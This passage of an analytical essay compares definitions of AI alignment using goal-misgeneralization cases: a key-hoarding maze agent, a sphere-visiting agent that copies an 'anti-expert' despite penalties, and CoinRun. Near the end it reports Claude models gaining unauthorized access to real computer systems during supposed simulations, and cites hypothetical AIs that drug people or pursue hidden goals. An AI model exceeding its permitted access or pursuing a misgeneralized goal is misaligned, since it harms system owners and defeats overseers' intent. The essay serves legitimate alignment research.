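This stays within 5% as long as q is no more than about 9%. "Occasionally" could easily mean more or less than that, so we can't tell whether the original agent is aligned at this tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, the agent would be misaligned even if it never chased its inventory. If we judge it by its worst result, it is misaligned under any tolerance smaller than a third.

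The verdict on the 2025 agents is firmer. Agents trained with few or no distinguishing levels got low returns on levels with many keys, so they are misaligned on those levels unless the definition allows a large shortfall in return.

Agents trained only on levels with many keys had the opposite problem and performed worse when keys were scarce. They are aligned on levels with many keys, where the original agent's alignment is in doubt, but less well aligned on levels with few keys, where the original agent does well. Neither kind of training produces an agent that is aligned over every mixture of keys and chests.

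### Could it have stopped collecting keys?

The capability-relative test is whether the agent could have done what its designers wanted. The evidence that it could is stronger here than in CoinRun, because to open the last chest sooner the agent only has to walk to it while holding a key, which it does repeatedly in training.

The agent also has to be able to tell when to stop collecting keys, by comparing the keys it holds with the chests that remain. It never needed to do this in training, because another key was always useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that similar networks can learn to behave appropriately in both kinds of level, but those agents had trained on both. Nobody has reported whether a little more training would teach the original agent to do the same.

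If the designers minded the delay, the agent therefore meets the condition about ability, but it hasn't been shown to meet the condition about telling the situations apart. The verdict is "not shown to be misaligned", though changing it would take less new evidence than changing the verdict on CoinRun.

### Keys for themselves, or keys for chests?

On the wrong-goal reading, the agent wants keys for their own sake, and perhaps chests too. On the wrong-belief reading, it wants only chests but acts as if keys were scarce and each extra key would open another chest. If Christiano's definition is read *de re*, an agent with the wrong belief is aligned.

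The wrong-belief reading is more plausible here than in CoinRun. The belief was true in every training level, and acting on it was a good way to open chests. This reading also explains why the agent collects so many keys, without assuming that the agent likes them. Agents trained only with plentiful keys did poorly, which fits this reading too, since they may have learned to treat keys as plentiful. But they may just have been bad at an unfamiliar kind of level.

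The agent chases the keys in the inventory display while it already has keys and there is still a chest to open. This is evidence against the wrong-belief reading, because an agent that wanted chests should use a key it has, even if it thought keys were scarce. A defender of that reading has to say that the agent both mistakes the display for keys it hasn't collected and thinks getting them matters more than opening a chest it can already open.

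On the wrong-goal reading, we need to assume only that the agent mistakes the keys in the display for keys it can collect. An agent that wanted keys and had collected all the real ones would then have no better option than to go after the ones in the corner of the screen. If it also valued chests, though, it should eventually give up on those keys and open a chest.

A simpler possibility is that the network moves towards anything that looks like a key. In training, the agent could use each key soon after finding it, so it probably seldom saw a long row of them in its inventory. Chasing the inventory keys might then be a visual error that is little evidence of what the agent wants. It would also be partly a capability failure, since trying to walk to a picture of a key doesn't collect any keys.

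In the 2025 version, the network receives the keys in the maze and the keys in the inventory as separate grids of numbers, so they no longer look alike. The agents still hoarded keys, so confusion about the display isn't necessary for the hoarding, even if it explains the chasing. This strengthens the case that these agents over-prioritize keys, but it doesn't show why.

Some further tests would help:

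- **Remove the chests.** An agent that still collects keys when the whole maze is visible and contains no chests is behaving as if it wants keys. Under the 2025 rules, an episode ends once the agent has opened as many chests as it can, so a level without chests would end immediately and the researchers would have to change that rule.
- **Show how many chests are left.** The agent would first need training in which the counter was useful, because otherwise it would have no reason to pay attention to it. If it then ignored a counter showing one chest and went on collecting keys, the wrong-belief reading would be much harder to defend.
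- **Start the agent with enough keys.** Give it three keys and three chests, and put more keys in the opposite direction. An agent that wants only chests and understands what it is holding should ignore them.
- **Hide the inventory.** If the chasing stops but the hoarding continues, the display caused only the chasing.

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. An agent might collect keys in a maze without chests out of habit, because collecting keys was always a good way to start a level. The results would be more convincing if several tests supported the same conclusion.

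### Does it have a goal at all?

By the interpretive standard, which Koch and colleagues use, the agent's goal is to "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". "Collect all the keys, then open the chests" would fit many of the same episodes, and so would η = 0.9. Under this standard, the agent is trying to do what its designers wanted, since all these descriptions include chests, but it is also trying to collect keys, and that often comes first.

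Christiano's definition doesn't specify how to judge an agent with mixed goals. If trying to open chests is enough, the agent is aligned in most episodes. If opening chests has to take priority, the agent is misaligned whenever it leaves a chest unopened to collect a key it can't use. "Partly aligned" describes its behaviour better than either verdict, but to make that precise, the definition would need a way to measure motives.

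The representational standard requires evidence from inside the network. The agent probably represents keys, because it reliably finds them even though their locations differ in each level. The inventory-chasing also suggests that images of keys influence where it goes.

The agent may not need to represent chests. In the 2025 mazes, a quarter of the squares are walls on average, which leaves about 127 open squares. With 10 chests, as in training, about one open square in 13 has a chest, so an agent walking from key to key would open some by accident. With 3 chests, as at test, only about one in 42 does. An agent that ignored chests would therefore still earn some reward in training, but much less at test.

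It probably wouldn't earn as much as these agents did in training, since it could find a chest for its last key only by chance. Making the chests invisible would show how much the agent depends on seeing them.

Researchers could also look for channels that track keys and chests and edit those channels, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. The forum post *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a project to extend that work to Heist, where an agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order and opens the matching locks before reaching a gem. But every key in Heist has a lock, so that agent never has to decide whether it has enough keys. The verdict for the original keys-and-chests agent under the representational standard is undetermined, although the agent probably represents keys and may well represent chests too.

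The verdict is also undetermined under the search standard, since nobody has looked for a search process in the network. The agent's detours don't require one, because a policy of moving towards the nearest visible key would produce many of them.

The definition from Shah, Irpan and colleagues applies whichever of these explanations is correct. The agent's tendency to collect surplus keys comes from its training, and the designers wouldn't endorse it as a reason for leaving a chest closed. The behaviour is therefore misaligned when the agent chases its inventory until time runs out. When it opens the last chest late, the reason is just as bad, but the behaviour is misaligned only if losing 2% of the return counts as a harm.

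## Is the cultural-transmission agent aligned?

The sphere-visiting agent receives its past reward as an input, so it has evidence of its mistakes while it is making them. It still follows its partner from one penalty to the next, which looks like pursuing the wrong goal. But it might be trying to find the right order and relying on its partner because the partner was never wrong in training.

### How the agent learned to copy

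The DeepMind team call the agent MEDAL-ADR, after the ingredients of its training: a memory (M), the expert (E), the expert's random dropping out (D), an attention loss (AL) and automatic domain randomization (ADR). The attention loss makes the network keep track of its partner by also training it to predict the partner's position relative to the agent's. ADR makes the training levels harder as the agent improves.

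Bhoopchand and colleagues also trained agents with components removed. Agents trained without the memory, the expert or the attention loss scored zero, and the one trained without an expert learned to avoid all the spheres.

This caution makes sense given the rules. The correct order is circular, and an agent may follow it in either direction. The first sphere it touches always counts as correct, and after each penalty the agent starts again as if the wrong sphere had been its first. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a 1 in 12 chance of being correct. DeepMind points out in its summary of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* that naive exploration therefore loses a lot of reward, whereas the expert always knows the order.

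ADR varies seven features of the training levels, including the size of the world, the number of obstacles, the expert's speed and how often the expert disappears. None of them affects whether the expert is right. To decide when to make the levels harder, the team used a measure of cultural transmission:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout (A_full), leaves halfway (A_half) or never appears (A_solo). An agent that ignores the expert gets a CT near 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves gets about 0.75, and one that also remembers gets close to 1. In the main training run, ADR made levels harder when CT rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75.

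An earlier agent, trained without ADR on four spheres in small empty worlds, first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by testing guesses. In that last stage its score was still rising, but its CT fell back towards 0. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the team avoided this stage in later training to concentrate on imitation. The reward for MEDAL-ADR favoured finding the right order by any means, but the team kept the levels at a difficulty where copying worked better than experimenting.

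### The anti-expert test

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent separately with each of three scripted bots: the expert, one that acts at random, and the anti-expert. The bot stayed for the whole episode. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in 32-by-32-metre worlds with obstacles and five spheres.

The agent did about as well as the expert when partnered with it, but far worse than a random policy when partnered with the anti-expert. The worlds were larger than those the agent had trained in, but their size can't explain the failure, because the agent did well in them with the expert.

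Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the expert bot scored 23.5 on average in a flat five-sphere world of this size without obstacles. Suppose from this that an episode has time for 24 visits. An agent that follows the anti-expert throughout gets 1 for the first sphere and loses 1 for each of the other 23, so its final score is −22.

The agent wouldn't need to follow the anti-expert for long to find out the right order. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E and the anti-expert goes from A to C to E to B, the agent receives three penalties by following it. C is therefore next to neither A nor E, so it must lie between B and D. E is next to neither C nor B, so it must lie between A and D. Only the correct circle fits. An agent that knew the rules and could reason this way would lose three points and then visit the other 20 spheres correctly.

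| What the agent does in 24 visits | Score |
|---|---|
| Follows the expert | 24 |
| Follows the anti-expert to four spheres, then uses the correct order | 18 |
| Touches no spheres | 0 |
| Follows the anti-expert throughout | −22 |

The agent therefore receives enough evidence, in principle, to solve the whole task, provided the anti-expert visits a new sphere each time. If the anti-expert only went back and forth between A and C, the agent would learn only that these two aren't neighbours, though it would still have good reason to stop following.

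### What the agent does without a good partner

MEDAL-ADR can't solve the task alone, but after a correct demonstration it keeps visiting the spheres correctly long after the expert has left. There are always two correct directions, and in 1,000 trials every complete correct circuit the agent made was in the direction the expert had shown, so it was copying the demonstration, not just taking it as a cue to start playing.

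Besides the episode in which the agent repeats a wrong route alone, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows one in which the bot is correct for 900 steps and then starts going wrong, and the agent goes wrong with it.

This second episode is more informative, although it is only one episode. The agent followed the bot to the wrong spheres even though it had just spent 900 steps earning reward with the correct order. It can remember an order when the bot leaves, so it didn't need to discover the correct one again.

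### Does the agent use the reward it receives?

Reward could be available to the network but have no lasting effect inside it, or have an effect there that doesn't change where the agent goes.

The reward is certainly available, and there is some evidence that it affects the network's internal activity. The DeepMind team found a unit in the network's memory, which they call the goal neuron, whose activity jumps when the agent enters a sphere, whether or not the sphere earns a reward. The jump is smaller if the sphere brings a penalty, but only when the expert is absent.

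So the network can register a penalty, and the presence of a partner seems to interfere with that. This is weak evidence about what the agent does with the information. It comes from plots of a few episodes, and the team didn't alter the unit to see whether the agent would change course. The 2022 paper reports the effect of penalties, but the journal version leaves it out. Other parts of the memory might also carry information about reward when a partner is there.

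The behaviour suggests that the agent makes little use of penalties when choosing a route. It ignores them while it follows a bad partner, and repeats a wrong route after the partner has left, when the goal neuron's response to penalties should be clearest. Feeding the network false rewards, such as a penalty after every correct sphere, would test this directly. If its route stayed the same, the reward input would not be influencing where it goes, at least in those episodes.

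### What it does and would do

Under behaviour alignment, MEDAL-ADR is aligned when it has an expert and badly misaligned when it has an anti-expert. It also falls short without a partner, because its designers wanted it to visit the spheres correctly and it can't. That failure looks like a lack of skill, but it counts under behaviour alignment whatever its cause.

The verdict under impact alignment is firmer here than for CoinRun, where it depended on whether missing a coin was bad. Touching a wrong sphere loses a point, so the agent does something bad by the intended goal whenever it follows the anti-expert. It also fails intent alignment if the situations considered include an anti-expert, because better copying would make the result worse, and a perfect copier would follow the anti-expert to every wrong sphere without delay.

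Under a dispositional definition, the verdict depends mainly on which partners the range includes. Suppose anti-experts accompany the agent in a share ρ of episodes and experts in the rest. If we take 18 as the best possible score with an anti-expert, the scores in the table put the agent 40 points short in each anti-expert episode. Its average shortfall is then 40ρ, compared with a best possible average of 24 − 6ρ. The agent stays within 5% of the best only if ρ is at most about 3%, whereas the corresponding limit for moved coins in CoinRun was about 12%. The limit is lower here because the agent loses nearly as much reward with an anti-expert as it would have gained with an expert, while the CoinRun agent only misses out on reward.

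However, "unreliable partners" is too vague a description of the range. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes a test in which the expert's movements were partly random, which never happened in training. The agent could still learn and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and follow successfully with 50%. It copes with a clumsy partner that is heading for the right spheres, but not with a skilful one that is heading for the wrong ones. The verdict could therefore be much better for a range with only clumsy partners than for one with even a few anti-experts.

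### Following the partner, or trusting it?

On the wrong-goal reading, the agent wants to do what its partner does. On the wrong-belief reading, it wants to visit the spheres in the right order and believes that its partner knows the order. Under Christiano's definition, read *de re*, the agent is misaligned on the first reading and aligned on the second.

An agent that wanted the right order might still follow an anti-expert despite the penalties, though the obvious objection to the wrong-belief reading is that it would respond to them. In training, the expert was always right, so if the agent touched a wrong sphere while following it, the agent must have strayed. The best response was to get back behind the expert. An agent that had learned this well would react to its first penalty with an anti-expert by following more closely.

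It is harder to explain why the agent would still follow its partner after 20 penalties. Suppose the agent initially assigns a one-in-a-million probability to its partner always being wrong, and that with a good partner, one visit in ten goes wrong through the agent's own mistakes. Each penalty is then ten times as probable with a bad partner as with a good one. After six penalties in a row, a bad partner and a good one are about equally probable, and after seven, a bad partner is about ten times as probable.

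Ignoring the penalties therefore counts against the wrong-belief reading if the agent weighs evidence sensibly. The agent could still have a wrong belief if it has no doubt at all about its partner, because no number of penalties can raise a probability of zero. Nothing in training would have taught the network to doubt its partner. But trust that no evidence can change is hard to tell apart from simply wanting to copy, as with the mouse that always believed the cheese was in the corner.

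The agent's behaviour after its partner leaves fits the wrong-belief reading quite well. An agent that wanted only to follow its partner would have nothing to do once the partner was gone, whereas an agent that had learned an order it believed was right would keep following that order. Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by describing the agent's unintended goal as "imitate demonstration", which also covers imitating from memory. Under that description, both readings predict that the agent will repeat a wrong route after its partner leaves.

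The episode in which the bot switches from the right order to a wrong one favours the wrong-goal reading. The rewarding order never changes during an episode, so an agent that wanted the right order had a strong reason to stick with the one that had been working. The wrong-belief reading needs the extra assumption that the agent trusts a partner it can see over its own memory, which is possible because the two never conflicted in training.

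Some further tests could help:

- Let the expert demonstrate the full order and then walk to an empty part of the world and stay there. An agent that wants to be with its partner should go too, and one that wants to visit the right spheres should stay with the spheres.
- Move the spheres at the moment the expert leaves, but keep the order of their colours. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest this to find out whether the agent remembers a path through the world or the order of the spheres. If it only retraces the path, it would be odd to say that it has a belief about the order.

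There may also be no fact about which of the two readings is right. In training, the expert always demonstrated the correct order, so the network could do everything it needed with a single representation of "the order to follow". Asking whether this represents the demonstrated order or the correct one might be like asking whether the mouse's "go left here" is a belief or a desire.

The evidence about the network's internals doesn't settle this. The DeepMind team trained a probe to detect from the agent's memory whether the expert was present, and found that a few units carried most of that information. Scrambling those units tested the probe rather than the agent, so it doesn't show that they guide the agent's movements. Still, the agent needs to locate its partner to follow it, and agents trained without the attention loss never learned to follow. MEDAL-ADR therefore probably has a representation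 of its partner that guides what it does.

The agent is misaligned in anti-expert episodes by the interpretive standard, because its behaviour fits "imitate demonstration" but not "visit the spheres in the right order". The verdict is undetermined by the representational standard, because the representation that guides the agent could be part of either goal. The verdict is also undetermined by the search standard. The wrong-belief reading is more plausible for this agent than for the CoinRun agent, because relying on the expert was a good way to find the right order and the agent had no better way.

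### Information the agent had but didn't use

Under the definition from Shah, Irpan and colleagues, a false belief does not excuse a system that had the information to correct it. So it matters that the reward was available, even if the network did not use it.

When the agent follows its partner to the first wrong sphere, it has had no sign that anything is amiss. Its only evidence is that it has a partner and that partners have always been right, so one could reasonably call this a mistake. By the fourth sphere, the agent has received three penalties, which can be enough to work out the entire order. If it keeps following, the cause is a tendency it learned in training, and the behaviour is misaligned on either reading. The verdict therefore changes during the episode, although the agent's policy stays the same.

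The capability-relative test requires more than available information. The agent must also be able to do what its designers wanted, and to tell when they wanted it. When the bot is correct for 900 steps and then goes wrong, the agent has already shown that it can visit the spheres in the right order in that world, and it can normally do so from memory. This is better evidence of ability than anyone has for the original CoinRun agent. But when the bot is wrong from the start, the agent would have to discover the order, which it can't do when it is alone.

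In both cases, it is uncertain whether the agent meets the condition of telling the situations apart. The goal neuron shows that the network can distinguish a rewarded sphere from a penalized one when no partner is present. Nobody has shown that it can do so when one is present, or that it can connect penalties with the partner being wrong. The verdict in both cases is "not shown to be misaligned", though the first comes closer to meeting the test.

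This also raises a doubt about calling the anti-expert case goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues define as requiring an agent that could achieve the intended goal, if necessary after a little further training. The capabilities they list for this agent are navigating its environment and imitating another agent. With an anti-expert, it also needs to explore, as it does in their description of the ideal case. The earlier four-sphere agent did learn to experiment after it had learned to copy, but in a much simpler game, and no one has reported trying this with MEDAL-ADR. Part of the failure may therefore be a lack of capability, even though the agent moves purposefully.

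### Whose goal counts?

All these verdicts assume that the intended goal is to visit the spheres in the right order. Shah and colleagues adopt that goal, and the reward measures it. But the DeepMind team built the game to produce an agent that learns from others, and they would have considered the project a failure if the agent had ignored the expert and found the order alone, however well it scored.

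If the intended goal is to reproduce whatever a demonstrator shows, the agent does just as well with an anti-expert as with an expert. The team's own measure even gives this result if one applies it literally. Suppose the anti-expert scores −22, the agent also scores −22 whether the anti-expert stays or leaves halfway, and the agent scores 0 alone. CT is then:

½ × (−22 − 0) / (−22) + ½ × (−22 − 0) / (−22) = 1

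This is the score for perfect cultural transmission. The team designed the formula for demonstrators that are good at the game and didn't apply it to anti-experts. Their verbal definition of cultural transmission is the extent to which the agent improves its score while the expert is present and afterwards, and by that definition the agent does very badly in the anti-expert episode.

The team's response to the failure is the best guide to what they wanted. They call it "objective misgeneralisation" and propose that an agent should learn which experts to copy and when to explore independently. So they valued imitation as a way of getting useful knowledge, and didn't want the agent to copy regardless of the result. On this view, the verdict on the anti-expert episodes is the same whether we judge the agent by the team's intention or by that of Shah and colleagues.

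Shah and colleagues differ more from the DeepMind team over an agent that works everything out alone. It would satisfy Shah and colleagues completely but lack the skill that the DeepMind team set out to create. MEDAL-ADR has that skill but would not fully satisfy Shah and colleagues. By the DeepMind team's standard, its inability to solve the game alone is not much of a defect, since they chose the levels to keep it dependent on the expert.

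### Training with unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's, so that the agent learns to be selective about whom it copies. They don't test this hypothesis. Shah and colleagues cite it as an example of a general remedy, more diverse training data, which worked in their version of CoinRun.

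None of the original training episodes distinguished copying the partner from visiting the right spheres, but episodes with an anti-expert do. An agent that copied its partner in them could lose up to 40 points an episode, so training would push it to attend to penalties. Even a small share of such episodes might have a considerable effect.

This fix could be hard to apply, though, because an agent needs something else to do once it stops following its partner, and agents that trained with no expert never learned to explore. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw experimentation emerge only in an agent that had already learned to copy. It might therefore be best to begin with reliable experts and introduce bad ones later, in levels simple enough for the agent to earn reward by exploring.

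The choice of bad partners in training matters too. If every training partner is either right throughout or wrong throughout, an agent could do well by deciding at the second sphere whether to follow its partner and never reconsidering. The second sphere is the first real test of a partner because the first always earns a point. Such an agent would pass the anti-expert test but fail with a bot that switches from right to wrong after 900 steps. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with diverse training is that designers have to anticipate the relevant kinds of variety before they use the system.

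They also discuss keeping several policies that all did well in training and asking a human when the policies disagree. For this agent, one policy might copy the partner while another checks whether following the partner earns reward. The two policies would agree as long as the partner was right and disagree soon after the penalties began. This would avoid having to list every kind of bad partner in advance, but only if one of the policies checked the partner this way. Training with perfect experts gives no particular reason for such a policy to develop.

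## Which features of a case make the definitions disagree?

In the table below, the verdict before each arrow is for levels like those in training, and the verdict after it is for altered levels. A verdict without an arrow applies to both. The altered levels are those where the CoinRun agent runs past a coin it could have reached, the keys-and-chests agent never opens its last chest, and the sphere-visiting agent keeps following an anti-expert after several penalties.

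| Definition or test | CoinRun | Keys and chests | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and behaviour alignment | Aligned → misaligned | Aligned → misaligned | Aligned → misaligned |
| Intent alignment | Aligned → misaligned | Aligned | Aligned → misaligned |
| Disposition, 5% tolerance | Aligned → misaligned | Aligned → undetermined | Aligned → misaligned |
| Capability-relative test | Not applicable → undetermined | Not applicable → undetermined | Not applicable → undetermined |
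| Trying, interpretive standard | Aligned → misaligned | Aligned → undetermined | Aligned → misaligned |
| Trying, representational standard | Misaligned or not applicable | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Trying, search standard | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Harm for reasons the designers would not endorse | Aligned → misaligned | Aligned → misaligned | Aligned → misaligned |

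These verdicts assume that a missed coin and an unopened chest are bad. The intent-alignment verdict for keys and chests also assumes that a flawless policy has time to open every chest and that nobody minds if it opens some late. If the trained agent's only failure is opening its last chest late, the two "misaligned" entries in its column hold only if the designers mind the delay. Task reliability has no row because it is a matter of degree.

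Most verdicts change when the agents' environment changes, although their weights stay the same. The verdicts under the representational and search standards don't change, because they depend on what is inside the network. So two people may disagree about whether the CoinRun agent became misaligned when the coin moved or was misaligned all along, and both may be right under different definitions.

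Changing one feature of a case at a time shows which verdicts depend on it.

### Which situations count

If the share of levels with moved coins rises from 10% to 15%, the CoinRun agent falls outside a tolerance of five percentage points. This changes the dispositional verdict but not the verdicts under the representational and search standards.

The verdict under the interpretive standard also depends on the situation. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions always stay fixed during training without anyone deciding that they should. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that keeps booking restaurants when its user would prefer video calls.

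In the three games, researchers chose the altered levels, but an agent can also cause a distribution shift itself. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees and keeps learning as it plays. The grid holds up to ten trees. When one is left, a new tree appears with a probability of about 9% per step, but when none are left, the probability is one in a million. At first the agent rarely chopped anything and did no damage. As it became more skilful, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave some standing. An output-based definition covers the situations an agent actually meets, which in this game depend on how skilful the agent becomes.

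### How closely the two goals match in training

Suppose the same policies are best for the proxy and for the intended goal in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for the proxy is very bad for the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may then produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof uses an agent that capably pursues the proxy in every situation.

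This agent also has a correct model of its world, apart from what it values, so its failure fits the wrong-goal reading and can't be due to a wrong belief. It is misaligned under Christiano's definition even in training, where it is aligned under every output-based definition. Like the theorem from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the proof shows only that such an agent is possible, and the CoinRun agent may have no model of its world.

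If the proxy matches the intended goal less closely, the problem can show up earlier under output-based definitions, because an agent that pursues the proxy already falls slightly short of the goal in training.

The two goals can produce the same behaviour even if training contains enough information to tell them apart. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, where the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light and not from pressing the button. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

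### Whether the proxy is a means to the intended goal

Suppose the maze contained pebbles instead of keys, and chests opened without a key. Suppose also that in training, every pebble lay behind a chest the agent had to open to reach it. An agent that wanted only pebbles would earn full reward in training, but it would leave most chests closed if the researchers moved the pebbles away from them.

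If the agent collected pebbles instead of keys, the intent-alignment verdict would change from aligned to misaligned, because even a flawless pebble collector would have no reason to open a chest. The wrong-belief reading would also be weaker, because pebbles, unlike keys, never helped the agent open a chest.

Two papers use "instrumental" in opposite ways. Langosco and colleagues call collecting keys an instrumental goal because keys are a means of opening chests. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "instrumental alignment" for cases where the intended goal is a means to the proxy. For example, a robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor to get it, until it discovers that it can use the soil in a potted plant instead. The paper uses "side-effect alignment" for cases where pursuing the proxy brings about the intended goal, as with a robot that likes sweeping dusty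 floors.

If the agents have goals of this kind, collecting keys and going right are both cases of side-effect alignment, so this classification doesn't explain why the agents' verdicts differ. They differ because keys remain a means to the intended goal after the shift.

### Whether the agent could have known better

Suppose the sphere-visiting agent no longer received its past reward as an input, but behaved exactly as before. It would lose the same number of points with an anti-expert, so it would still be misaligned under behaviour alignment. But under the definition from Shah, Irpan and colleagues, its behaviour would be a mistake, because it would have no way of knowing that the route was wrong. The main objection to the wrong-belief reading would also disappear, since the agent would no longer be ignoring penalties.

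Removing the agent's reward input could also change the dispositional verdict, if "the best possible" return means the best that an agent with the same inputs could achieve. After the first sphere, each visit earns a point if the partner is an expert and loses one if it is an anti-expert. If the agent had no way to tell them apart without the reward input, its best policy would be to follow every partner, as long as fewer than half were anti-experts. With anti-experts in 10% of episodes, the verdict would therefore change from misaligned to aligned.

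Whether the agent uses the information matters mainly for the capability-relative test. Evidence that penalties affect the network while a partner is present would move that test's verdict closer to "misaligned".

Even a written description of the task may not be enough. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten examples in which the system asked for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. The prompt also said that the system gives the answer once it knows the values of all the variables. When the researchers asked for the value of 6 + 2, the model replied, "What's 6?"

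A similar question about information arose in 2026 with much more capable systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, examines cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests that the instructions described as simulations. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe the tests were simulated. In September, it judged the behaviour misaligned, citing recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. Anthropic showed the same evidence, without the preceding context, to separate copies of the model that worried it most, and they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Giving that model clearer evidence also made little difference to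 its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The September judgement fits the definition from Shah, Irpan and colleagues. The verdict is less clear under Christiano's definition, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the task they had been given.

### Which standard for having a goal applies

Two agents could match each other move for move in every possible CoinRun level, one by following fixed rules for running and jumping, and the other by searching for the sequence of moves that takes it furthest right. Output-based definitions, dispositional definitions and the interpretive standard depend only on behaviour, so each gives both agents the same verdict. Under the search standard, the rule-following agent is neither aligned nor misaligned, while the searching agent is misaligned, even in training levels where it always gets the coin.

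The forum post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* attributes to Evan Hubinger the view that the most important catastrophic failures are intentional, meaning that they come from a wrong objective. Anyone who agrees has more reason to care whether a network contains an objective and searches for ways to achieve it than someone who worries more about systems behaving badly in new situations, whatever the cause.

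### Whose intention sets the target

The CoinRun agent was clearly meant to get the coin, but the intended goal is less clear in another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach it. Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems".

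A designer who wanted lines and a designer who wanted yellow objects could have trained this agent with the same reward. Under behaviour alignment, the agent is usually misaligned with the first designer's goal and aligned with the second's. The other definitions also need an intended goal, so changing it can change their verdicts too. Two people who disagree about this agent may therefore be using the same definition of "aligned" but assuming different intended goals. The training reward can't settle which goal was intended, because the target in training was always a yellow line.

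The sphere game would raise the same issue if the DeepMind team had wanted an agent that copied its partner regardless of the result.

The preference for yellow may also be partly an accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the target through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a different random seed could change the preference.

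Screens make yellow by mixing red and green light, so an agent that relied on the green channel would respond to the yellow gem but might not detect the red line. A designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have to ask whether it preferred the gem or couldn't see the line.

### What an experiment could settle

If two people knew what an agent would do in every possible level and understood everything about its network, any remaining disagreement about whether it was aligned would be about what "aligned" means or what the designers wanted.

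Several of the "undetermined" verdicts depend on facts such as how often the keys-and-chests agent leaves a chest closed, whether penalties affect the sphere-visiting agent's route, and whether any of the networks performs search. People who knew these facts could still disagree about which levels count, how much failure to tolerate, and whether an agent that moves right by following a fixed rule is trying to do anything.

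People's choice of definition can also depend on factual beliefs. Jha and colleagues argue that disputes about alignment aren't only about values. Almost nobody wants AI systems to take over, so Jha and colleagues infer that researchers who prioritize other problems must find a takeover implausible. Such researchers might instead think that nobody can prevent one, but that is also a factual belief. Similarly, someone who judges the CoinRun agent only by its output may do so because they expect the coin to stay where it is.

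Jha and colleagues also distinguish concepts that are merely different, such as "red" and "square", from those that are incompatible, such as "red all over" and "green all over". Many verdicts on the three agents are merely different, such as dispositional verdicts that cover different ranges of levels. The definitions conflict more when someone has to decide what to improve. For example, making an agent better at following its partner would raise its score when the partner is an expert but lower it when the partner is an anti-expert.

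### Can we separate wrong goals from lack of ability?

Intent alignment, Christiano's definition and the capability-relative test all require distinguishing an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that lacks ability, but behaviour alignment and task reliability don't.

Rohin Shah has doubted that failures divide cleanly into these two kinds. Shah expected performance to improve smoothly as networks grew and received more data and computing power.

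If we infer an agent's behavioural objective from everything it does, and assume that it always acts optimally, then it can never fall short of that objective, and every failure counts as a failure of goals. When the sphere-visiting agent got stuck with its view upside down, we would have to conclude that it was aiming to get stuck. To avoid this, we have to decide which behaviour counts as a mistake, and we can't do that from behaviour alone.

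*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets, and calls the division "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint". But it points out that an agent needs some capability even to evaluate a target, because it has to understand whether and how it could reach it. Correcting false beliefs about which targets are reachable would therefore reduce both kinds of failure.

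Shah and colleagues later counted a system as capable of anything it could do after a little tuning. Their example is an imaginary assistant that chooses flights using three weights, for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Anyone can change these weights directly, so the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight even if it never does. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no weight for that. If it learns from a user's past choices that she likes expensive night flights, when she actually dislikes them, it has the wrong goal but doesn't lack ability.

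Neural networks don't have weights labelled this way, and "a little tuning" is vague, so Shah's doubt remains. But some cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred. The sphere-visiting agent's failure with an upside-down view is very different from its competent pursuit of an anti-expert. The doubt matters more when an agent chases pictures of keys, or when it may be unable to explore without a reliable partner. In those cases, it is better to leave the capability-relative verdict undetermined.

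### Does "misgeneralization" name two problems?

Nate Soares argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023) that people use "misgeneralization" for two different problems. In his example of the first, an AI system cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases, so once it becomes powerful it locks people in cells and drugs them. In the second, the system never cares about happiness. It has other desires, such as for energy and memory, which happen to produce helpful behaviour in training but stop doing so when the system becomes more capable.

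Fixing the system that drugs people requires giving it a better concept of happiness. The other system never cared about happiness, so fixing it requires getting it to care about one particular concept at all. Soares finds "misgeneralization" misleading for both, but especially for the second system, because it wasn't guided by a concept of happiness that it could extend wrongly.

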